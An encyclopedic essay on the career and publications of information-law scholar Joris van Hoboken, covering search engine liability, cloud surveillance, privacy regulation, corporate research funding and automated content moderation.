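# Joris van Hoboken: career and work in information law

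## Education, digital rights work and the doctorate on search engines, to 2012

Joris van Hoboken (Hoorn, 1978) is a Dutch legal scholar who works on online platforms, digital infrastructure and fundamental rights. Since March 2024 he has been full professor of information law at the University of Amsterdam. He is the founding director of the DSA Observatory, a research hub on the Digital Services Act, the European Union's 2022 regulation on the duties of online intermediaries. He moved from mathematics to law, worked for a digital rights group, and then wrote a doctoral thesis on search engines and freedom of expression.

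Information law is the law on the production, distribution and use of information. It brings together questions that law faculties usually treat as separate subjects. A newspaper article on the web, for example, can raise a copyright question about its photograph, a privacy question about the person it names and a telecommunications question about the network that carries it. The Institute for Information Law (IViR, from its Dutch name) is the research institute for the field in Amsterdam's law faculty. Van Hoboken wrote his doctorate there and now sits on its board of directors.

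The table gives his degrees and main posts. Most of the dates come from his University of Amsterdam staff profile, *Prof. J.V.J. (Joris) van Hoboken*, and his entry in the university's register of professors, *prof. mr. dr. J.V.J. van Hoboken*.

| Date | Degree or post |
|---|---|
| 1997 | First-year degrees in theoretical mathematics and in physics and astronomy, both cum laude |
| 2002 | Graduate degree in theoretical mathematics, University of Amsterdam, cum laude |
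| 2006 | Graduate degree in law, University of Amsterdam, cum laude |
| 2006, until 1 September | Co-director, Bits of Freedom |
| 2006–2012 | Doctoral research, IViR |
| 2007–2017 | Board member, Bits of Freedom (chair 2012–2016) |
| 2008 | Visiting scholar, Berkman Center for Internet & Society, Harvard University |
| 23 March 2012 | Doctorate in law, University of Amsterdam |
| 2013–2016 | Postdoctoral research fellow, Information Law Institute, New York University |
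| 2015–2016 | Visiting scholar, NYU Stern Center for Business & Human Rights |
| 2016 | Lecturer, Cornell Tech |
| 2016–2017 | Affiliate scholar, Center for Internet & Society, Stanford Law School |
| Until September 2022 | Chair "Fundamental Rights and Digital Transformation" (part-time), Vrije Universiteit Brussel, supported by Microsoft |
| 2022–2024 | Professor of law (part-time), Brussels School of Governance |
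| Since 1 March 2024 | Full professor of information law, University of Amsterdam |

### Mathematics, law and Bits of Freedom

In 1997, Van Hoboken earned two Dutch first-year degrees, which certify that a student has passed the first year of a university programme. He continued only in mathematics to a graduate degree. He taught in the law faculty before he had a law degree. From 2003 to 2006, according to *Joris van Hoboken*, an entry in the media and arts wiki Monoskop, he worked on "Conflict resolution", a critical introduction to law for first-year students. He also worked as a paralegal at the Hogeschool van Amsterdam, the city's university of applied sciences. He wrote his law thesis about new Dutch rules on access to personal data in criminal proceedings and how limits on that access affect citizens' interests.

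By then he was working at Bits of Freedom, a Dutch organisation that campaigns for privacy and free communication online. It lobbies legislators and monitors what police and companies do with personal data, and it helped found European Digital Rights, the Brussels-based association of such groups. Van Hoboken was one of Bits of Freedom's directors until 1 September 2006 and began his doctoral research that month.

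Van Hoboken joined the board of Bits of Freedom in 2007, during a pause in its work that lasted from 2006 to 2009. After resuming, the organisation campaigned successfully for net neutrality, the rule that an internet provider may not block or slow down particular services, and in 2012 the Netherlands became the first European country to put that rule into law. Van Hoboken became chair that year and held the post until 2016, according to an older profile, the Vrije Universiteit Brussel's *Joris Van Hoboken*. He therefore spent nearly the whole of his doctorate on the board of a group with declared positions on matters close to his research, including internet filtering. He has also advised the Dutch Data Protection Authority, the regulator that enforces privacy law.

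### Who answers for a link

The thesis rests on the law of intermediary liability, the rules on when a company that carries, hosts or links to other people's content is legally responsible for it. If a tenant posts a false accusation against a landlord on a forum, the tenant is liable, and these rules determine whether the landlord can also sue the forum, the tenant's internet provider and the search engine that links to the post. They matter for free speech because a company that risks paying damages for someone else's words has good reason to remove anything doubtful, even if it is true.

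The EU's main law on this at the time was the E-Commerce Directive of 2000. It exempted companies from liability if they merely transmitted data or stored temporary copies to speed up transmission. Hosts were also exempt, provided they acted promptly once they knew of illegal material. The directive also barred member states from imposing a general duty to monitor what users do.

The directive gave search engines no exemption of their own and only required the European Commission to examine later whether links and "location tool services" needed rules. In the meantime, Austria gave search engines an exemption modelled on the one for access providers, while Spain chose conditions closer to those for hosts. The Netherlands passed no special rule, so a Dutch court facing a complaint about a search result had to apply general tort law. Van Hoboken wrote about this gap in a 2008 article in the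 Dutch journal *Computerrecht*, titled in translation "The liability of search engines: exception without rules or rules without exception?"

He spent part of that year at Harvard's Berkman Center, a research centre on the internet and society. He also published on search engines and the Dutch data protection act, wrote on free expression and the governance of search for the European Audiovisual Observatory, and joined a large team that included several IViR colleagues for a study of user-created content. Many of the thesis's topics already appear in the titles of these publications.

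### The thesis: *Search engine freedom*

Van Hoboken defended the thesis on 23 March 2012. His supervisor was Nico van Eijk, a specialist in media and telecommunications law at IViR, who continued to write with him for years afterwards. Kluwer Law International published the thesis that October as a 432-page book, *Search Engine Freedom* (van Hoboken, 2012), on what freedom of expression implies for how the law governs web search engines.

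The dissertation won a 2014 dissertation prize from the Praemium Erasmianum Foundation, the Dutch body that also awards the Erasmus Prize. In its report, printed in the foundation's *Joris V.J. van Hoboken*, the selection committee calls the dissertation "extraordinary" and its position on freedom of speech nuanced. The same page lists Natali Helberger, another IViR scholar, as a second supervisor. The report is one paragraph long and does not test the legal argument, so it is better evidence of what a panel of academics thought of the work than of whether the argument is sound.

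*Search Engine Freedom*, Van Hoboken's doctoral thesis, explores how search engines can fit into freedom of expression doctrine, which developed around speakers and publishers. A search engine writes almost nothing of what it shows. It copies and indexes pages, then returns a ranked list of other people's work, and the ranking largely determines what people read. The thesis develops a theory of the legal relations among governments, search providers, users and those who put information online. It draws its legal material from Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the freedom to receive information as well as to impart it, and from the First Amendment to the United States Constitution.

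Van Hoboken compared search engines with the press, internet access providers and public libraries. The choice of comparison matters a great deal because it affects whose freedom is at stake. A newspaper has editorial freedom, so nobody has a right to appear in it and the state may not dictate its front page. If a search engine resembles a newspaper, that freedom is mostly the search engine provider's own. An access provider is more like a postal service. People value it for passing everything on untouched, and the speech that deserves protection is that of its customers and the sites they visit. A library also selects material, but it does so for its readers, often with public money and under a professional duty to offer a broad collection.

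None of these comparisons fits completely. A search engine selects like an editor, but it covers far more material than any editor has read, and its users expect it to find what they asked for. American courts had leaned towards the press comparison. In 2003 a federal court in Oklahoma dismissed a claim by Search King, a company whose sites had dropped in Google's ranking, because it considered a ranking an opinion protected by the First Amendment. That reasoning could give a dominant company constitutional protection against regulation. European law leaves more room to regulate. Article 10 allows restrictions that have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim and are necessary in a democratic society, and the Strasbourg court has long given states wide discretion over commercial speech. European states could therefore treat ranking as expression and still regulate it, provided they justified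 doing so.

Article 10 restricts state interference with free expression, but the European Court of Human Rights has also held that states must sometimes act to make that freedom real, for instance by protecting pluralism in broadcasting. Legislators who want diverse search results can cite this duty, but if they specify what counts as diverse, they begin to decide what the public finds. The book discusses the proper role of government, as well as industry self-regulation, and ends with recommendations on which parts of the existing framework for search media could be improved.

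Requiring search engines to be transparent is a milder demand than controlling their results. The book treats the lack of transparency about ranking and selection as a separate issue from user profiling and personalised results. A site that falls from the first page to the fifth loses most of its visitors, and its owner usually cannot tell whether the cause was a general change in the software, a penalty or a complaint. But if the exact formula were fully disclosed, people could write pages to exploit it. The book also examines a more modest tool for search, the separation rule from media law, under which publishers and broadcasters must keep advertising recognisably apart from editorial matter. Applied to search, the rule would let users see which results someone has paid for without regulating the ranking.

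Filtering by access providers raises the same concerns at the network level. It makes a page unreachable for all of a provider's customers, including those who already have its address. The subject was in dispute in the Netherlands as van Hoboken finished his doctorate. In November 2011 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case between the Belgian provider Scarlet and the rights organisation SABAM, that a court may not make a provider filter all its customers' traffic at its own expense and for an unlimited time. The ruling left open whether a court could order a provider to block one named site. In January 2012 a court in The Hague ordered two providers, Ziggo and XS4ALL, to block the file-sharing site The Pirate Bay, and litigation over the site continued in the Dutch courts for years.

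### A worked case

A hypothetical dispute shows how the theory divides the claims. A building contractor finds that the top search result for the firm's name is a local news site's report of a fraud inquiry that ended without charges. The contractor threatens to sue the search provider unless it removes the link.

The contractor can invoke the right to private life in Article 8 of the Convention, which covers reputation and ranks equally with Article 10. Even an accurate article about the inquiry may harm the contractor, because the inquiry produced no result and the article is the first thing every prospective customer sees.

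The search provider can argue that the words belong to someone else and it only points to them, or that choosing results is its own expression. The two arguments are in tension, but American law lets a company make both, because a 1996 statute shields online services from most claims over other people's content even when they edit and select. Making both is risky in Europe. In 2010 the Court of Justice held, in a case about Google's advertising links, that a service can rely on the hosting exemption only if its role is neutral, "merely technical, automatic and passive". A provider looks less passive if it describes its ranking as editorial judgment.

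The news site can rely on its freedom to impart information. Its article stays online, but far fewer people will find it. If a court orders the removal, the state has interfered with the site's speech and must justify that. If the provider complies with the letter without a court order, the site's position is much weaker, because Article 10 binds states and gives nobody a general right to use a private company's property as a platform. The Strasbourg court reasoned this way in *Appleby v United Kingdom* (2003), where campaigners wanted to collect signatures in a privately owned shopping centre. They lost, largely because they had other ways to reach the public. It is harder to say whether a website has such alternatives without the dominant search engine.

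People who use search engines have a right to receive information, but they are the party least able to exercise it. Someone about to hire a contractor, for example, cannot complain about a missing link because they do not know it has been removed.

A court can weigh all this. It can ask why the contractor did not go to the news site first, or limit the order to searches for the firm's name. But most such demands never reach a court. The provider instead compares the value of one link among billions with the cost of a lawsuit, and removes the link. A vague liability rule therefore affects free expression, because it leaves decisions about other people's rights to a provider with a financial interest in removing the link.

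### What later law did with the question

Two years after the defence, the Court of Justice decided a dispute much like this one. Mario Costeja González wanted Google to stop showing, in searches for his name, links to 1998 newspaper notices about a forced sale of his property. In *Google Spain* (13 May 2014), the court held that a search provider is itself responsible under data protection law for the personal data in its results, and may have to remove a link even if the linked page is lawful. It added that, as a rule, the individual's rights outweigh both the provider's economic interest and the public's interest in finding the page, with an exception for cases such as people in public life. The court described the provider's interest as economic and hardly considered the newspaper's freedom to impart information. The judgment thus gave full weight to the complainant's interests and rather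 little to the others identified in the thesis. Van Hoboken wrote a case note on it for a Dutch human rights law journal and an article for information professionals, "Google Edit for People Search?" In *GC and Others* (2019), the court explicitly weighed internet users' freedom of information.

EU legislators chose to regulate search ranking through disclosure. A 2019 regulation on fairness for businesses that depend on platforms requires search engines to publish the main parameters of their ranking, but not the algorithm itself. It also gives some help to the news site in the invented case, because a business whose site is removed from the results or moved down because of someone's complaint may inspect that complaint, though the person searching is not told about it.

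The Digital Services Act did not fully close the gap left in 2000. It places heavy duties on the largest search engines but has no liability exemption specific to search, so courts still have to decide case by case which of the old categories a search engine belongs to.

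## New York University, 2013 to 2016: surveillance, cloud services and privacy law

In 2013 van Hoboken moved to New York University (NYU), and his main subject shifted from search engines to surveillance and privacy. He was a postdoctoral fellow at the Information Law Institute, a law school centre that studies how law, policy and social norms affect the flow of information. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum directed it in those years. In her theory of privacy, "contextual integrity", a flow of information is acceptable if it fits the norms of the setting it came from. For example, a patient who tells a doctor about an illness has not agreed to let an employer know.

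Van Hoboken wrote about cloud surveillance with Ira Rubinstein, a senior fellow at the institute and a former Microsoft lawyer. Seda Gürses, a computer scientist, was a postdoctoral fellow in NYU's media department, according to the author note in *Let's first get things done!*, by Aouragh, Gürses and colleagues. She and van Hoboken later wrote about encryption and about how companies build software.

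Van Hoboken also held several shorter posts. In 2015 and 2016 he was a visiting scholar at the Center for Business and Human Rights at NYU's Stern School of Business. He taught at Cornell Tech, Cornell University's technology campus in New York City, in 2016. He was then an affiliate scholar at Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society until 2017.

### Dutch data in American clouds

In June 2013 newspapers began to publish documents that Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), had copied from the agency. They described PRISM, a programme through which the NSA obtained data from American internet companies. Van Hoboken had already been working on the legal side of such access for more than a year. Dutch universities were moving email and files from their own computers to those of cloud providers, many of them American. SURFdirect, part of the joint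 IT organisation of Dutch higher education, had commissioned a study of whether the US government could obtain the data.

The resulting report, *Cloud Computing in Higher Education and Research Institutions and the USA Patriot Act* (van Hoboken, Arnbak and van Eijk, 2012), appeared in Dutch in September and in English in November. Axel Arnbak was a researcher at IViR, and Nico van Eijk had supervised van Hoboken's thesis. The Patriot Act, the American anti-terrorism law of 2001, dominated public discussion, but a different provision turned out to matter more.

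Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, lets the government compel American providers to hand over the communications of foreigners outside the United States. A special court approves the general procedures each year but not the individual targets. A target does not have to be a suspect, because "foreign intelligence" includes information that bears on American foreign policy. A Dutch professor who corresponds about gas pipelines through an American email service could be a target. The professor also has little protection under the US Constitution, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that the Fourth Amendment did not cover a search of a Mexican citizen's property in Mexico.

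Van Hoboken and colleagues concluded that foreigners abroad have no constitutional protection, and only minimal statutory protection, when US agencies demand their cloud data. They added that Dutch and other European agencies can also demand such data, including to help the United States, but must stay within national constitutions, the European Convention on Human Rights and the EU Charter. Moving data to a Dutch provider would therefore change which safeguards apply without ruling out government access.

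A passage from the report, reproduced in Colgate University's *Cloud Computing in Higher Education and Research Institutions* (2012), also warns of a chilling effect, since scholars may communicate less freely if access is always possible. The report was a study of statutes, so it could not test this prediction or count the requests for data. Wilma Mossink, a legal adviser at SURF, told the Dutch trade paper Computable that it was hard to find out how often governments obtained cloud data, so nobody could say how large the risk was. CBS News likewise reported the access as something American law allowed in theory.

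The Snowden documents supplied some of the missing evidence. In *Obscured by Clouds or How to Address Governmental Access to Cloud Data from Abroad*, Van Hoboken, Arnbak and Van Eijk (2013) wrote that the leaks seemed to confirm large-scale use of these legal powers. Arnbak's citation dates the working paper 30 May 2013, a few days before the first leak, but the version of 9 June mentions PRISM. On 10 June, Arnbak (2013) presented the findings to European diplomats at the EU's mission to the United States.

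The three expected the surveillance to hurt American cloud companies and hoped this commercial pressure would push governments to negotiate. In a passage that the business magazine CFO quoted, they wrote that "it will be hard", but that an agreement on limits to foreign intelligence gathering and better protection for foreigners "must be possible".

### What companies can do by themselves

Providers encrypted more of their traffic and redesigned their services without waiting for a treaty. In *Privacy and Security in the Cloud*, van Hoboken and Rubinstein (2014) examined how such measures interact with surveillance law, aiming for what their subtitle calls "some realism about technical solutions".

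Two events in 2013 show why realism about encryption was needed. In October the *Washington Post* reported that the NSA and its British counterpart were copying traffic from the private cables between Google's data centres. Google could stop this by encrypting the cables, but that would not protect the data from an order under section 702, because Google holds the keys and has to comply. A provider can leave the keys with its customers instead, but then it can no longer search their mail for them or easily restore an account after a lost password. The government may also demand help from the provider. It ordered Lavabit, a small encrypted email service that Snowden had used, to hand over the key that protected all its customers' traffic, and the owner closed the service in August.

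Encryption can force an agency to stop tapping cables and serve a legal order instead. How much this helps a European customer depends on the law that governs the order, and that law changed slowly. In January 2014 President Obama issued a directive that recognised the privacy interests of all persons regardless of nationality and limited the purposes of bulk collection, as Rubinstein and Peter Margulies recounted on the legal site Lawfare in 2021. The EU's Court of Justice still struck down the arrangements under which companies sent personal data to the United States, in 2015 and again in 2020, in cases started by the Austrian activist Max Schrems. In 2020 it found that section 702 set no adequate limits and that Europeans had no effective remedy. A new arrangement followed in 2023, with a special review court for complaints from Europe. It resembles the agreement that van Hoboken, Arnbak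 and van Eijk had thought possible, though it took ten years and two court rulings to reach, and the American side relied on an executive order that a later president could revoke.

### Encryption and the people under surveillance

Digital rights groups mostly welcomed encryption without such reservations. Van Hoboken, who chaired one of these groups, worked with Gürses and Arun Kundnani, a writer on race and surveillance, on a critique of how the movement argued. The critique grew out of an April 2014 workshop on "Infrastructures of Empire", which NYU's Gallatin School co-sponsored. It appeared in a journal section that the Social Science Research Council describes in *Crosscurrents Special Section* (2016).

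In *Crypto and empire* (2016), Gürses, Kundnani and van Hoboken criticise the way campaigners described surveillance after Snowden. Campaigners said that agencies had moved from watching particular suspects to watching everyone, and that encryption could make mass surveillance too expensive to be practical, forcing agencies to choose targets again. The three writers support the movement and regard encryption as a useful defence, but they object that this reasoning treats targeted surveillance as the acceptable alternative without asking who the targets are. They argue that surveillance has racial, gendered, class and colonial aspects, and that a debate about technology and cost leaves out the people who live under it.

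A campaign against mass surveillance can succeed completely without raising the political question of whether a state may track and kill a particular person. If an agency tracks a man in Yemen by his phone's location and then kills him in a drone strike, the surveillance is as targeted as it can be, and encrypting his messages would not have hidden the phone.

George Danezis, a privacy engineer at University College London whose work the article discusses, published a critical reply within 48 hours. Gürses, Kundnani and van Hoboken began an answer. An unfinished draft, written by several people and quoting his objections at length, survives in the online archive of Constant, a Brussels arts association. Danezis asked whether the surveillance programmes really select people by race, gender or class, or simply follow the national and economic interests of the states that run them. He cited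 surveillance in Greece, where in his view only technical protection and control over one's own technology could have helped. He also thought the article defined politics too narrowly, because it seemed to exclude protest in the name of the rule of law or good government.

The draft's answer is that political elites do not work out their interests separately from ideas about race and empire. This claim is difficult to test, because if every national interest already contains such ideas, no selection practice could count as evidence against it. The draft's answer on Greece is stronger. Danezis had looked at the surveillance of elites, and encryption and policy reform may well help them. But migrants and refugees in Greece have their movements policed, which encryption does little to stop.

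The draft also has a good argument about end-to-end encryption, which lets only the two ends of a conversation read it. Governments seldom go to court over the encryption between a customer and a company's website, where one end is a business that can be made to hand over data. They object, and talk about terrorists, when both ends are private individuals. In 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple help unlock the iPhone of an attacker in San Bernardino, California. According to the draft, campaigners who respond to such cases by checking whether the attacker used encryption have already conceded that its legality depends on who uses it. The draft includes a note raising the question of what technologists should do in practice, but no worked-out answer.

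Sarah Myers West cites the criticism when she argues in *Cryptographic imaginaries and the networked public* (2018) that disputes over what is mathematically possible have displaced the underlying conflict between state security and privacy.

### European privacy law seen from New York

Van Hoboken kept publishing on European law while he was abroad. His five-page note on *Google Spain*, the "right to be forgotten" judgment, appeared in the 2014 volume of the journal *European Human Rights Cases*. The University of Amsterdam also lists two talks he gave in October 2016, one in Palo Alto on what the right to be forgotten means for intermediary liability and one in Brussels on its consequences for public archives.

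Van Hoboken and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, a privacy scholar also from IViR, wrote a 2015 article on the scope of the EU's special privacy rules for electronic communications. The rules dated from 2002 and applied mainly to telecom companies, so text messages had protection that WhatsApp messages largely lacked. In 2017 both worked on a study for the European Parliament about the Commission's proposal to replace those rules.

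In *From Collection to Use in Privacy Regulation?* (2016), van Hoboken compared the European and American frameworks and considered whether privacy law should govern the collection of data at all, or only its use. The chapter appeared in *Exploring the Boundaries of Big Data*, a collection by van der Sloot, Broeders and Schrijvers (2016). The Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy, which advises the Dutch government, published the collection while working on the regulation of big data.

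In EU law, the "processing" of personal data includes collection, storage, use and disclosure, so a company needs a legal ground and a stated purpose even to collect it. The United States has no general statute of this kind for companies, and some of its older laws mainly regulate how data is used. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, for example, a credit bureau may keep files on most adults without asking them, but it may release a report only for listed purposes, such as a loan decision.

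Supporters of regulating the use of data rather than its collection argue that hardly anyone reads consent forms and that valuable uses often become clear only after the data has been collected. For example, a supermarket that collected loyalty-card data for discounts may later want to use it to warn everyone who bought a contaminated product. In 2014 a council of scientific advisers to President Obama recommended that policy focus more on actual uses of data and less on its collection.

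But stored data creates risks before anyone uses it. Hackers can steal it, a new owner can use it for a different purpose, and, as the cloud studies had shown, a government can demand it. Misuse also happens inside organisations, where the people whose data is misused cannot see it. The definition of "collection" can also be manipulated. Until 2016, a Pentagon manual counted electronic data as collected only once someone had processed it into intelligible form, so an agency could store large amounts of data without it counting as collected.

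European legislators can add rules on the use of data, but they cannot simply give up the rules on collection in exchange. The European Court of Human Rights held in *S. and Marper v United Kingdom* (2008) that merely storing data about someone's private life interferes with the right to privacy, whatever happens to the data afterwards. The Dutch council's advice is ambiguous on this point. *Big Data and Security Policies* (Broeders, Schrijvers and Hirsch Ballin, 2017) calls for a "crucial shift" from regulating collection to regulating analysis and use, yet describes the new rules as additional protection.

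### Software that never stops changing

Rules on collecting data and rules on using it both assume that someone can say what a piece of software does with data. In *Privacy after the Agile Turn*, Gürses and van Hoboken argue that changes in the software industry have made this much harder to say. Van Hoboken presented the chapter in Leuven in November 2016, and it was published in a handbook in 2018.

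They describe three changes that happened together. Companies used to sell a finished program in a box, and now they run it as a service. The program has moved from the customer's computer to the cloud. Developers have replaced the "waterfall" method, in which a team plans the whole product before building, testing and releasing it, with "agile" methods, in which the team continually releases small changes and watches how users react.

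A hypothetical homework app illustrates how the move from installed software to online services affects privacy rules. In 1998 a school would have bought the app on a disc and run it on its own computers. The pupils' marks stayed there, and a lawyer could review the program knowing that it would still be the same months later. The modern app runs on rented servers, with one outside company analysing clicks and another handling logins. In October the developers test a reminder button by showing it to half the pupils and recording when everyone opens the app. By January they have a log of which children do their homework after midnight. Nobody set out to collect information about family life, and the app has changed since its privacy review in August.

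The example illustrates the chapter's main legal difficulties. Responsibility is hard to assign because the app combines services from several companies. The school chose the app, but the developer chose the analytics firm, which may change its own software at any time. Privacy law also tends to assume that a product has a finished design that can be assessed before release, and this app never does. Limiting data collection is harder too, because the developers need the click data to build the app. Gürses and van Hoboken stress that this need is separate from any wish to make money from the data, so a ban on advertising would not remove the midnight log.

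The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, addresses part of this problem. Since May 2018 it has required companies to protect privacy both when they design their data processing and while they carry it out, and to review their risk assessment if the risk changes. But the developer has to notice that a new button changes the risk, and a team that releases several changes a week has little reason to look. Constant updating also has an advantage, because the developer can delete the log and fix the fault for every school in an afternoon, which nobody could do with software on a disc.

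In 2017 Gürses and van Hoboken worked with other researchers on a study for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, of how developers of mobile apps could put the GDPR into practice. Gürses then applied the argument to her own discipline in *Privacy Engineering Meets Software Engineering* (Kostova, Gürses and Troncoso, 2020), which reviewed the academic literature on building privacy into systems and found that it typically leaves out these conditions of production in order to reach general results. Engineers who follow that literature can design a careful system for one team to build, but no single team builds the homework app, because parts of it belong to companies that its developers do not control.

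## The Brussels chair supported by Microsoft, and his first work on AI

In November 2017 van Hoboken became a half-time professor at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB), a Dutch-speaking university. IViR announced the appointment on 28 November in *Joris van Hoboken appointed to Chair "Fundamental Rights and the Digital Transformation"* (2017). VUB had founded the chair that year with support from Microsoft. He remained a senior researcher at IViR, where he was studying smartphone privacy, fairness in news recommendation and the use of the GDPR against data-driven discrimination.

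The chair belonged to the law faculty and was based in Law, Science, Technology and Society (LSTS), an interdisciplinary research group. Paul De Hert, a VUB scholar of human rights and data protection, oversaw it as academic promotor. According to IViR, its purpose was to study how digital technology changes society and how Europe regulates that change, with special attention to relations with the United States.

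Van Hoboken also supervised doctoral students. "Measuring the Brussels Effect through Access Requests" (2021), a project with the data protection researcher René Mahieu and others, closely fits the transatlantic aim. The team asked companies for the data they held on European and Canadian residents. After the GDPR took effect, compliance improved for the Canadians too, although the regulation did not formally protect them.

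Van Hoboken's mandate as chairholder ended on 1 October 2022, according to the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB). Earlier that year he had joined the Brussels School of Governance, a VUB institute, where he was a part-time professor until 2024. He no longer works at VUB, and two of its pages that still present him as a professor there, one of them as chairholder, are out of date.

### Corporate money for research on technology companies

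VUB interviewed van Hoboken at the 2018 Computers, Privacy and Data Protection (CPDP) conference, an annual event in Brussels, and asked him about Microsoft's influence. The conference ran from 24 to 26 January (CPDP, *The Internet of Bodies*, 2018). He answered that the agreement with Microsoft explicitly guaranteed "full academic freedom", and that the company had a good reputation in this respect. He also thought his three years in New York had been "an added bonus" for Microsoft, because he knew how Americans viewed these subjects.

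A guarantee of this kind stops a sponsor from dictating conclusions, but it has less effect on which subjects attract money and which scholars get the posts. Van Hoboken served on the programme committee for a discussion of these problems in Amsterdam on 23 October 2019. The call for papers, IViR's *Money talks?* (2019), pointed out that technology companies both fund research and control data that researchers need. It mentioned the Campaign for Accountability, which had identified 329 research papers with direct or indirect Google funding. Oracle, which was fighting Google in court, turned out to be one of the group's funders.

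The call also mentioned a dispute over Palantir, a company that sells data analysis software to governments. In 2018 academics objected to its sponsorship of the Amsterdam Privacy Conference, and their statement *Funding Matters* demanded that the conference end it. The University of Amsterdam lists van Hoboken among that conference's organisers. The programme of the 2019 event listed a Palantir engineer on the funders' panel, alongside people from the European Research Council, the Open Society Initiative and the university.

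According to the published report, *Money Talks?* (2020), the participants concluded that disclosure was necessary but insufficient, and that universities might need new bodies to review funding. They also observed that corporate money is sometimes the only way to get critical resources, and they considered public funders part of the problem. The report gives no general rule on which funding a university may accept. The meeting was held under the Chatham House rule, which forbids attributing remarks to speakers, so these conclusions cannot be credited to van Hoboken personally.

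More pointed criticism followed in the *New Statesman* article *How Google quietly funds Europe's leading tech policy institutes* (Clarke, Williams and Swindels, 2021), which reported that six European institutes had taken tens of millions of pounds from Google, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft over five years. Researchers at such institutes said they felt no outward pressure. One anonymous academic saw a subtler influence, in which companies find scholars who already hold agreeable views and amplify "the criticism they can structurally live with". A contract that protects academic freedom does not address this concern, because the chosen scholars may sincerely believe everything they write.

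Clarke and colleagues write about VUB's Brussels Privacy Hub, a mainly Google-funded centre that De Hert co-founded, but do not mention van Hoboken or the Microsoft chair. A VUB spokesperson told them that Google, "like other industry partners", had paid at least €50,000 a year towards another professor's chair. Microsoft's contribution may have been on a similar scale, but VUB's page on the chair gives no figure. Van Hoboken spent a decade on the board of Bits of Freedom, which makes him an unlikely example of the kind of uncritical academic the article describes.

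The argument has since widened from grants to infrastructure. AlgoSoc is a Dutch research programme to which van Hoboken contributes. Its *Open letter to the Executive University Board* (2025) criticised the University of Amsterdam's reliance on Microsoft, Google and Amazon. The letter noted that almost all Dutch universities had by then moved to such companies' cloud services. Van Hoboken had studied the legal risks of that move in 2012.

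### Which services count as hosts

While he held the chair, van Hoboken also worked for the European Commission. From 2018 to 2021 he was a member of the EU Observatory on the Online Platform Economy, a group of experts that advised the Commission. In 2018 he completed a study for the Commission, *Hosting Intermediary Services and Illegal Content Online*, with the copyright scholar João Quintais, the economist Joost Poort and Nico van Eijk, all colleagues at IViR.

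The study deals with the scope of Article 14 of the E-Commerce Directive, the liability exemption for hosts, after nearly two decades of change in online services. The article covers services that store information for their customers, which in 2000 described companies that rented out server space. Online marketplaces also store their sellers' listings, but they rank and advertise them too. In 2011 the Court of Justice held that eBay could lose the exemption for offers it had helped sellers to present or promote.

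This gave marketplaces a reason not to search their listings for counterfeit goods. A marketplace that searched might learn of illegal offers and become liable if it left them up, or might appear too active to count as a mere host. The Commission continued to consider what hosts should do about illegal material until the Digital Services Act replaced these rules in 2022. One popular answer was to have software find it.

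### Scepticism about automated removal

Van Hoboken told VUB in January 2018 that social media companies expected a great deal from artificial intelligence in countering illegal content and hate speech. "I am very sceptical about that", he said. He explained that algorithms work well for people in the majority and badly for those who are "a statistical outlier", which systematically disadvantages certain groups.

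Suppose a filter wrongly removes 1% of harmless posts in a country's main language and 10% in a minority dialect that makes up 5% of all posts. The company can present the overall error rate of about 1.5% as a success, even though dialect speakers lose one in ten of their harmless posts.

He developed this scepticism in the Transatlantic High Level Working Group on Content Moderation Online and Freedom of Expression. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania ran the project with IViR and a partner foundation, with support from the Dutch embassy in Washington. The group met three times in 2019, in England, California and Italy. Van Hoboken was on its steering committee and wrote or co-wrote four of its papers, including one on the EU's proposed rules against terrorist content and one, with the American lawyer Daphne Keller, on how to design liability laws.

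The paper on AI, *Artificial Intelligence, Content Moderation, and Freedom of Expression*, came out in February 2020. Van Hoboken wrote it with Emma Llansó of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights organisation; Paddy Leerssen, then a doctoral candidate at IViR; and the sociologist Jaron Harambam. It covers both the software that detects and removes posts and the recommender systems that select what users see (Llansó et al., 2020).

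One of their key recommendations is that no law should require companies to automate content moderation. They also say that protection from liability should not depend on using filters. Supporters of such laws argued that filters had improved so much that refusing to use them was negligent. Llansó and colleagues reply that using filters without regard for the harm they do could also be negligent. They accept voluntary use if users can complain and a person can review the result.

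### What has aged since GPT-2

Part of their case was technical. The simplest filters they describe block listed words in any context. Others recognise files that someone has already identified. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, for instance, turns an image black and white, resizes it, divides it into a grid and calculates a numerical fingerprint from the changes in brightness, so that a slightly altered copy still matches. This method can find copies of known photographs but cannot classify new ones. Some nudity detectors counted skin-coloured pixels and could wrongly flag a picture of a desert.

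Software that classified new text needed thousands of examples labelled by hand, and it did poorly on languages and groups missing from those examples. The developers of Perspective, a Google tool that scored comments for "toxicity", advised against using it for automated moderation. The most advanced text generator the paper discusses is GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on eight million web pages.

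Those limits applied to the systems of 2020. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of downloadable models that take a platform's written policy and a post as input and reason about whether the post breaks the policy. A platform can therefore change a rule without collecting thousands of new examples. The leading general models of 2026 can also process images and follow conversations in many languages, so they can often distinguish a slur from a complaint that quotes it. Cost is still an obstacle to running such a model on every post, and OpenAI warned that a conventional classifier with enough good training data could still do better.

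Companies now rely heavily on automation. TikTok said in 2025 that automation accounted for more than 85% of the removals under its rules. Meta said in January 2025 that it had begun using large language models for a second assessment of some posts before acting on them. It also estimated that one or two of every ten recent removals might have been mistakes, which shows that systems in daily use can lag far behind the best models. The 2020 judgment that the technology was "neither reliable nor effective" is too sweeping today, and a case against compulsory filters can no longer rest on it.

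Several of the other arguments apply even if the software works well. People who label posts often disagree about what counts as hate speech. In those cases there is no correct answer for a better model to find, so it would only apply one answer more consistently to everyone on the platform. Greater accuracy may also require more intrusion on privacy, since a model can interpret a joke more accurately with data on who is speaking to whom. And because rights belong to individuals, each user affected by a wrong decision needs some way to object. A filter that is right 99.9% of the time still makes 500,000 wrong decisions a day on 500 million posts.

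Llansó and colleagues' most ambitious argument is that a legal duty to screen posts and block them automatically exactly fits the definition of prior restraint, a restriction on speech before publication, however well the screening works. Prior restraint is especially suspect in free speech law because the public never sees what the censor stopped. They acknowledge that society broadly accepts such screening for spam, malware and images of child abuse, but warn against extending it to other speech.

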